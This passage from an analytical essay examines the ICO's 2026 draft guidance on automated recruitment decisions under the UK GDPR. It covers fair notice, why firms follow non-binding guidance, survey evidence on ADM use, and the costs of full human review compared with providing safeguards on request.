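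The recruitment report mixes existing legal duties with requests for cooperation. The ICO says employers must either apply the safeguards or make sure a human is meaningfully involved in every decision about a candidate. This fairly summarises Articles 22A and 22C, which would bind employers even without the report. The ICO also expects developers of recruitment tools to review their design and marketing. Articles 22A to 22D regulate the controller's decisions, and a company that only sells the tool is usually not the controller, so the ICO is mostly asking such companies to cooperate.

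One way to tell an existing duty from a new one is to ask whether it would remain if the ICO withdrew the draft. The ban on presenting rubber-stamped decisions as human ones clearly would remain, because the statute now contains the word "meaningful" and Inside Privacy calls the demand for active involvement the ICO's "long-standing view".

The duty to explain the actual outcome would probably remain too. The statute requires information about the decision, which the ICO interprets as enough information for people to "meaningfully understand the decision" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*). But a court might accept a shorter explanation than the ICO wants.

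The requirement that reviewers understand the system's logic is less likely to hold up in court, because a judge could decide that a loan officer who did all the work independently did not need to understand it. The draft also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision when they can't tell which ones are significant. This goes beyond the statute, because Article 22C gives customers no right to human intervention in decisions that are trivial for them. The advice is still prudent, since a company that wrongly treats a decision as insignificant will deny the safeguards to someone entitled to them.

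The ICO says the reformed provisions clarify a position already in its earlier guidance. This is convincing on rubber-stamping, which the EU guidelines ruled out in 2018, when the UK was still a member state. If the law has not changed on this point, employers whose managers rubber-stamped rejections before February 2026 were already making solely automated decisions, which the old Article 22 prohibited unless an exception applied. But this does not show that all five of the ICO's criteria were already law.

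### Fair notice and legitimate expectation

Fair notice is the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before anyone punishes them for breaking it. TikTok relied on this principle when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigated how the company had handled children's data in the second half of 2020. The DPC published its guidance on children's data, the Fundamentals, in draft on 18 December 2020 and in final form a year later. TikTok argued that judging its conduct by the final text would be "an impermissible retrospective application of regulatory standards".

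The DPC's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023) rejected most of this argument. The GDPR had applied since May 2018 and was binding with or without guidance. Its provisions are deliberately general, so a regulator that had to explain them in detail before applying them would often be unable to enforce them. But the DPC accepted that it would be unfair to judge TikTok by anything that arose from developing the Fundamentals, and said it would use the GDPR and the guidance available at the time.

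Here the regulator limited itself by distinguishing between restating the law and extending it. The draft's status remains unclear. It was available for the last two weeks of the period under investigation, so on a literal reading it could count as guidance available at the time. But any new standard in it would also have arisen from the development of the Fundamentals, so the reasons for excluding the final text would apply to the draft too.

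The DPC's concession resembles section 127, under which a UK court need not consider a code when deciding a question about a time before the code was in force. Section 127 covers only codes, so a controller who wants the same protection for ordinary guidance has to argue for it from general principles of fairness.

Under the related doctrine of legitimate expectation, English courts can hold a public body to a clear and unqualified assurance unless the public interest justifies breaking it. Final guidance may contain such an assurance, but a draft rarely can, because the regulator has publicly said that the text may change. The ICO said that responses would help it provide "any further clarity needed" in the final version, which suggests refinement more than reversal, but that is not a promise to keep any particular passage.

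### If the final text differs from the draft

Suppose an employer automatically rejects applicants with less than three years' experience. Relying on the ICO's payment card example, it treats the cut-off as a fixed rule and offers no safeguards. In its final guidance, the ICO then classes such cut-offs as decisions. An applicant rejected in September 2026 sues because nobody would review her case.

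The employer could argue that its reading was reasonable and that the regulator once seemed to share it. But the court has to decide what Article 22A means, and the draft cannot take away a right that the statute gives the applicant. Legitimate expectation does not help the employer much, because it concerns what the ICO may do, and the applicant made no promise. The final guidance wouldn't settle the case in her favour either, since the court could prefer the employer's reading.

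The draft would be more useful against a fine. The UK GDPR requires the ICO to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, along with any mitigating factors. An employer that had followed the regulator's published view in good faith could argue for a smaller fine or none. The argument would be stronger if the draft had discussed experience requirements, because an example about payment cards gives an employer little assurance about hiring. The argument would also lose its force soon after the final text appeared. The DPC, for example, treated the Fundamentals as having "immediate application and operational effect" from the month it published them.

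If the final guidance is more lenient than the draft, the employer may have hired extra reviewers to meet a standard that the ICO later dropped. Recovering that money would be difficult, since the employer chose to follow a text that was not binding. The General Court dismissed Meta's claim for damages over the EDPB's opinion as manifestly lacking any foundation in law.

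## What do organisations do before the guidance is final?

The risk of paying for a standard that the ICO later drops gives employers a reason to wait, but those that change nothing may already be breaking the law. Suppose a company's hiring managers read only the applications that a scoring tool ranks highly, and reject the others on the strength of the score. During the interim period, the time between the draft and the final text, the company can:

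- make the review real, by having managers weigh every application;
- accept that the rejections are automated and add the safeguards in Article 22C;
- call the tool "decision support" and carry on;
- switch the tool off, or delay introducing it;
- wait for the final text before deciding.

A UK employer can comply with the rules on automated decision-making by introducing real human review, providing the safeguards or switching the tool off. If it switches the tool off, someone must read everything by hand. If it relabels the tool or waits, candidates still receive rejections that nobody has considered, and they still have no way to challenge them. An EU employer has less choice, because it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

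Waiting for final guidance is much easier to defend before a company starts using a tool, because the delay costs the company some months of savings without taking away any candidate's rights. Once the tool is running, every month of waiting adds rejections that the company may have to answer for.

### The "decision support" label

Many employers had adopted the label before the draft appeared. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO found that most thought their tools supported decisions rather than made them. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand, and regarded this as meaningful human involvement.

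The evidence the employers supplied suggested otherwise. Managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases did not intervene in those rejections at all. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when they had many applications to review. The ICO considered the manager who only glanced at the red candidates typical enough to use as its case study.

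An employer could easily make this mistake in good faith. Its recruiters choose how much weight the tool gives to qualities such as adaptability, and its managers press the button at the end. People are involved at both stages, but none of them considers the rejected candidate's answers. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) adds to the confusion by defining ADM in recruitment as the use of algorithms "to help decide" what happens to an application, which also describes decision support.

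An employer that had worked through its process in writing might have noticed the problem. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the findings, *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), many employers had not completed a data protection impact assessment before using candidates' data, or had written one that did too little to reduce the risks.

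The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, in which case employers in general do worse than these findings suggest. But the ICO had set out to scrutinise major employers, which receive more applications than most and have more reason to automate. The findings therefore show a serious problem among these employers, but not how common it is elsewhere.

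The ICO finished collecting this evidence in January 2026, before the new articles took effect and before it published the draft. An employer that admitted to using ADM in 2025 risked admitting to a breach of the old prohibition, so employers had more reason then than now to avoid calling their systems ADM. The findings are therefore a baseline for judging later conduct and cannot show how anyone responded to the draft.

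### Sixteen commitments

The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably using ADM to make decisions about jobseekers. On 31 March it confirmed that they had "committed to acting on our recommendations". It did not name them or say what each had agreed to change.

The commitments are the clearest sign that employers will act before the guidance is final, but they are weak evidence that the draft prompted them to. The ICO announced the commitments on the day it published the draft, so the organisations had committed before they could read the published text. The new statute had also only just taken effect, and a letter from the regulator was probably persuasive in itself.

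A commitment also doesn't show that managers have changed what they do. The manager in the ICO's case study had already been trained to review every score. To show that its commitment had an effect, one of the 16 would need figures such as the share of low-scoring applications its managers opened before and after the change, and how many rejections they reversed.

Changes made since March could have several causes, including the statute and the draft guidance. The statute is enough to explain why an employer now lets rejected candidates ask for human review. The draft is a more likely cause if an employer has started to train recruiters in how the scoring model works, because Article 22A does not mention training. To measure the draft's influence, researchers could look for changes that Article 22A does not mention, and compare employers that had heard from the ICO directly with similar ones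 that had not.

### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Better evidence on companies' motives comes from the United States. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people who dealt with federal agencies' guidance. The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017 and usually lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About half the interviewees worked in industry, a quarter in the agencies, and most of the rest in campaign groups and unions. He found them by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. This is a good way to learn how guidance works in practice, but it cannot show what percentage of firms follow it.

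Parrillo's interviewees said companies often felt they had no practical choice but to follow guidance, though this was far from universal. He attributes the pressure to four features of the regulatory system, most of which the officials who write the guidance do not control.

The most powerful incentive to follow guidance is the need for approval in advance. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so it designs its studies as the FDA's guidance suggests. Delay can do as much harm as refusal. Carmakers defer to the Environmental Protection Agency because they cannot ship a new model until the agency certifies its emissions, and a year's delay lets a competitor get ahead. A paper mill renewing its emissions permit can argue with the same agency, because its old permit remains valid until the new one arrives.

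Companies that deal with a regulator repeatedly also want its goodwill. Examiners regularly inspect banks under rules so complicated that banks inevitably break some, and banks hope that an examiner who trusts them will be lenient. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". Another interviewee thought a bank might give up a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid annoying its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million. Several people who had worked with the FDA thought companies' fear of retaliation was exaggerated, but the companies still followed the guidance because of that fear.

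The third source of pressure is the company's own compliance officers. They want to know what they have to do, and many are not lawyers and care little whether an instruction comes from a regulation or from guidance. A lawyer who lectured to a group of them found that they were surprised by the idea of challenging an agency over its procedures.

Finally, companies fear enforcement. How much they fear it depends on the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. Bad publicity can be expensive too, but mainly when the victims do business with the company. Parrillo cites studies in which share prices fell by much more than the expected penalties after accounting fraud, but only by about the amount of the penalties after pollution.

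Companies often ignore guidance where all four pressures are weak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has so few inspectors that it would visit the average employer about once a century. Its fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former official at the agency said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". A different agency inspected mines four times a year, and mine operators received guidance constantly and treated it as a normal part of business.

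### How strong the pressures are in the UK

UK employers do not need the ICO's permission to use a scoring tool, so the strongest pressure Parrillo describes does not apply to them. Most also have no continuing relationship with the regulator. The 16 organisations that received letters are somewhat like a bank, because they have made a promise to a regulator that may check whether they kept it. An employer that has never heard from the ICO is more like the American manufacturer.

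Compliance staff may make up for some of this. The ICO wrote its draft partly for data protection officers, who can add it to company policy without asking whether a court would enforce it. But hiring managers are the ones who read job applications. They are under pressure to fill vacancies and will resist a policy that triples their reading.

The risk of enforcement is harder to assess. The ICO has promised to hold employers to account if they fail to respect people's information rights, and another regulator fined Uber under similar law. But rejected candidates rarely know how the employer made the decision, so violations are unlikely to be detected. Bad publicity may worry a bank more than an employer, because the people a bank's system refuses are potential customers.

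Banks may also feel more pressure because they answer to more than one regulator. In one American case, a bank disagreed with the consumer protection regulator, and a second regulator would not let the bank grow until it had settled. If UK financial regulators took a similar interest in automated lending, the ICO's draft could influence lenders more than the ICO's own powers would suggest. Parrillo's findings suggest that large companies with compliance departments and a regulator they know will act early, and that small employers will do little. This prediction is based on another country's agencies, and nobody has tested it on this draft.

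### When the guidance is only a draft

Some of the people Parrillo interviewed described companies that followed drafts. The chief regulatory officer of Becton Dickinson, a large maker of medical devices, said he generally followed FDA guidance even when it was only a draft. A law firm partner said companies tried to follow one FDA draft that she considered inconsistent with the binding regulation. Both examples come from an industry that needs approval in advance, so they are a poor guide to how a UK retailer would treat the ICO's text.

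When guidance stays in draft for a long time, companies also have trouble knowing whether to follow it. Parrillo (2018) told a committee of Congress in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* that an agency may leave guidance unfinished because it lacks the staff to deal with the comments, or because its officials cannot agree on them. If the agency is merely short of staff, the draft still reflects its view and companies would be wise to follow it. They would be unwise to do so if the officials disagree, but outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case.

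The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended two remedies in 2017. An agency could say which of its drafts reflect its current thinking, or state in each draft that it will automatically adopt or withdraw the text after a certain time. The ICO has come close to the first by telling employers that it expects them to follow its draft. It has not adopted the second. It has already moved its target date for the final guidance, and employers cannot know whether the delay comes from workload or from doubts about a passage they rely on.

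Consulting on a draft can also make companies less willing to comply. Parrillo notes that people may accept guidance an agency simply issues, but resist it when the agency is openly tentative. A hiring director who dislikes the cost of reading every application can point out that the ICO is still considering comments on its draft.

### Lawyers, contracts and suppliers

Law firms have mostly advised employers not to wait. In mid-May, two weeks before the consultation closed, *Algorithms in the hiring room* (James and Capper, 2026) advised employers to review their recruitment processes and their terms with suppliers and agencies. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* advises employers to check whether tools they regard as decision support are in fact making decisions. The advice is sensible, but it does not show that clients followed it. Law firms also have a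 commercial interest in recommending reviews.

The UK firms' caution contrasts with what Parrillo heard about the drug industry, where a company's regulatory staff tended to treat guidance as law and its lawyers were more willing to argue for departing from it. The UK firms may be more cautious because the duty they describe comes from the statute, and the draft guidance mainly adds detail.

A contract can require an organisation to follow draft guidance that has no legal force of its own. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agency and adds the ICO's five criteria to their contract. The agency must then meet all five or risk a claim from its client, even if the ICO later drops one. An agency with many clients may find it simplest to apply the strictest client's terms to everyone. An employer unsure about the final text could instead require the agency to comply with the statute and the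 guidance "as updated", which leaves the agency with more of the uncertainty.

Software suppliers could change more behaviour than any single employer. In the United States, many doctors' practices pay specialist companies to handle their bills to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. These companies learn the detailed guidance and follow it, so the practices comply better than they would alone. A recruitment software supplier could have a similar effect by hiding each score until the manager has opened the candidate's answers, blocking bulk rejections, or recording which applications nobody opened.

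The ICO suggests that the developers of these tools may need to produce new advice for customers. Its earlier audits noted that many suppliers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, although employers were using them that way. Suppliers can therefore avoid the cost of redesigning their tools by adding a contract term saying that the tool only supports decisions and that the customer must review every result. Such a term may help the supplier in a dispute with its customer, but it does not make anyone read the red applications.

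It is unclear how many suppliers this affects. The ICO cites a government study that counted about 6,000 AI companies in the UK, of which 1,684 said they had capabilities in "autonomous and agent systems". The ICO uses the smaller figure as a rough estimate of the number of companies developing automated decision-making (ADM), but warns that companies chose the description themselves and may have done so for marketing reasons.

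### What the surveys say about use, checking and delay

In its draft impact assessment, the ICO relies on surveys to show that businesses use ADM, that they supervise it unevenly and that unclear rules hold them back. Some of the surveys come from the government and one comes from the ICO. Two of the figures on uncertainty come from ANS, an IT services company, and the technology news site TechRadar.

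| Finding | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of businesses handling digitised personal data use ADM, and 10% of large ones | Government survey, 2024 | Businesses classify their own systems |
| 84% of AI adopters check outputs, 67% check them significantly, and 2% have no oversight | Government research on AI adoption | Covers AI in general, including uses that involve no decision about a person |
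| 34% of larger firms call regulatory compliance a top barrier to adoption | ANS, 2025 | Compliance can be a barrier even when the rules are clear |
| 37% of business leaders have no plans to bring AI into their workplaces, largely because rules are unclear | TechRadar, 2025 | Concerns AI in general, and plans more than conduct |
| About half of ADM adopters find the lack of regulatory clarity a challenge | ICO study, 2025 | Leaves out businesses that decided against ADM |

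The figure of 1% is probably too low. The ICO attributes it partly to the use of "decision support" systems that keep a human involved, but it found that most of the employers it had spoken to were wrong to describe their systems this way. If other businesses often make the same mistake, many will have said in the government's survey that they do not use ADM when they do. The ICO's estimate of 44,000 businesses relies on the 1% figure, so it is probably too low as well. It is also imprecise, because 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%.

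Other surveys give very different numbers. The ICO mentions one by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 people working in UK recruitment and human resources reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc asked individuals about hiring, while the government asked businesses about everything they do, so the results do not conflict. Zinc's respondents also did not have to decide whether the practice met a legal definition, which may have made them more forthcoming.

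Surveys use "ADM" to mean different things. According to Bank of England research that the ICO cites, 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024 and 55% of their AI applications involved ADM, but only 2% of the ADM applications were fully autonomous. The other 98% could include both applications where loan officers study every file, so their decisions are not ADM in law, and applications where loan officers just click "confirm".

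The same ambiguity affects the 84% figure. The employers who spoke to the ICO required managers to look at a dashboard of scores, so they could truthfully have told a survey that they checked the outputs. The figure shows that very few organisations admit to having no oversight, but not how many applications a person read.

The surveys offer little evidence on whether organisations delayed adopting ADM. In the ICO's own study, the businesses that found the rules unclear had adopted it anyway. TechRadar's figure is for businesses that were holding back, but it covers all kinds of AI and predates the draft, so it cannot show whether they hesitated because the guidance was still in draft. A survey by the Institute of Student Employers suggests that recruiters were not hesitating much, since the ICO reports that 70% of the employers surveyed expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment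 over the next five years.

### Forty-three hours or nine

The choice between real review and the safeguards depends partly on how many people will ask for a review. Suppose the employer whose manager left 650 of 1,000 applications unread rejected all 650 candidates. Spending four minutes reading each of those applications would take about 43 hours. If the employer provides the safeguards instead and 4% of the rejected candidates ask for a review, the 26 reviews will take just under nine hours at 20 minutes each.

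The 4% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share who ask | Reviews | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 26 | 9 |
| 10% | 65 | 22 |
| 20% | 130 | 43 |
| 44% | 286 | 95 |

The two methods take the same time when 20% of candidates ask, because one review on request takes as long as reading five applications. If each review took 40 minutes, perhaps because candidates sent new evidence, the methods would take the same time at 10%. The last row uses the proportion of people in the Dutch survey who complained to an organisation after it made an adverse decision it could not explain. Rejected job applicants may be less likely to complain, since they can apply elsewhere, but an employer that sends unexplained rejections could receive far more than 26 requests.

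The safeguards also require work that does not depend on the number of requests. The employer must tell all 650 people about the decision and how to challenge it. If software writes these explanations, this takes almost no extra time per candidate. If someone spends a minute checking each one, that adds nearly 11 hours, bringing the total to about 20. Setting up the safeguards involves rewriting notices, creating a way to handle requests, training reviewers and possibly paying the supplier for better explanations.

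If the set-up takes 100 hours, an employer using automatic explanations recovers that time during the third recruitment round, because it saves about 35 hours a round compared with reading every application. If someone checks every explanation, the employer saves about 24 hours a round and recovers the time during the fifth. A company that recruits on this scale once every few years would do better to read the applications.

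Full review protects candidates much better than the safeguards do. If the tool wrongly rejects 2% of the 650, it makes 13 mistakes. Under full review, a manager would see all 13, but would probably still miss some. Under the safeguards, reviewers see only the candidates who ask. Even if wrongly rejected candidates asked at five times the assumed rate of 4%, fewer than three of the 13 would get a review, and the employer saves time largely because most of the mistakes go unexamined.

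Relabelling the tool is attractive because it appears to cost nothing, but an employer that gets the label wrong has denied the safeguards to all 650 people. If the ICO or a court later finds that the label was wrong, the employer may have to write to them, review cases from months earlier and explain why it did not act on a report that described its process.

### What can wait for the final text

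Waiting is useful only when the final guidance might change what an employer should buy or build. An employer whose managers reject candidates on the score alone is making automated decisions, however the final guidance is worded. It can start offering reviews now, and will lose little if the ICO later changes its examples.

Waiting makes more sense where the draft goes further than the statute or leaves a question open. An employer might put off an expensive course on the logic of its scoring model until it knows whether the ICO still wants every reviewer to understand that logic. A company with a fixed experience requirement does not know whether the ICO's final guidance will treat the cut-off as a decision. It could spend thousands of pounds on a new system to be safe, or it could offer a human review to anyone who asks. Offering reviews would cost little if few people asked, and the company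 could stop at any time.

The ICO attributes most of the cost of new processes, contracts and record-keeping to the legislation, so a company that waits for the final guidance before doing anything is mostly delaying its compliance with the Act.

Some measures are also easier to undo than others. An employer can shorten a notice, relax a contract at renewal or stop reading low-scoring applications in the next recruitment round, but it cannot easily give a job to a candidate it wrongly rejected in June if someone else started work in September. A cautious employer would therefore begin with cheap measures that protect candidates while the post is still open, such as having a manager read the amber applications before anyone sends a rejection, and wait to redesign its software until the ICO has published the final text.
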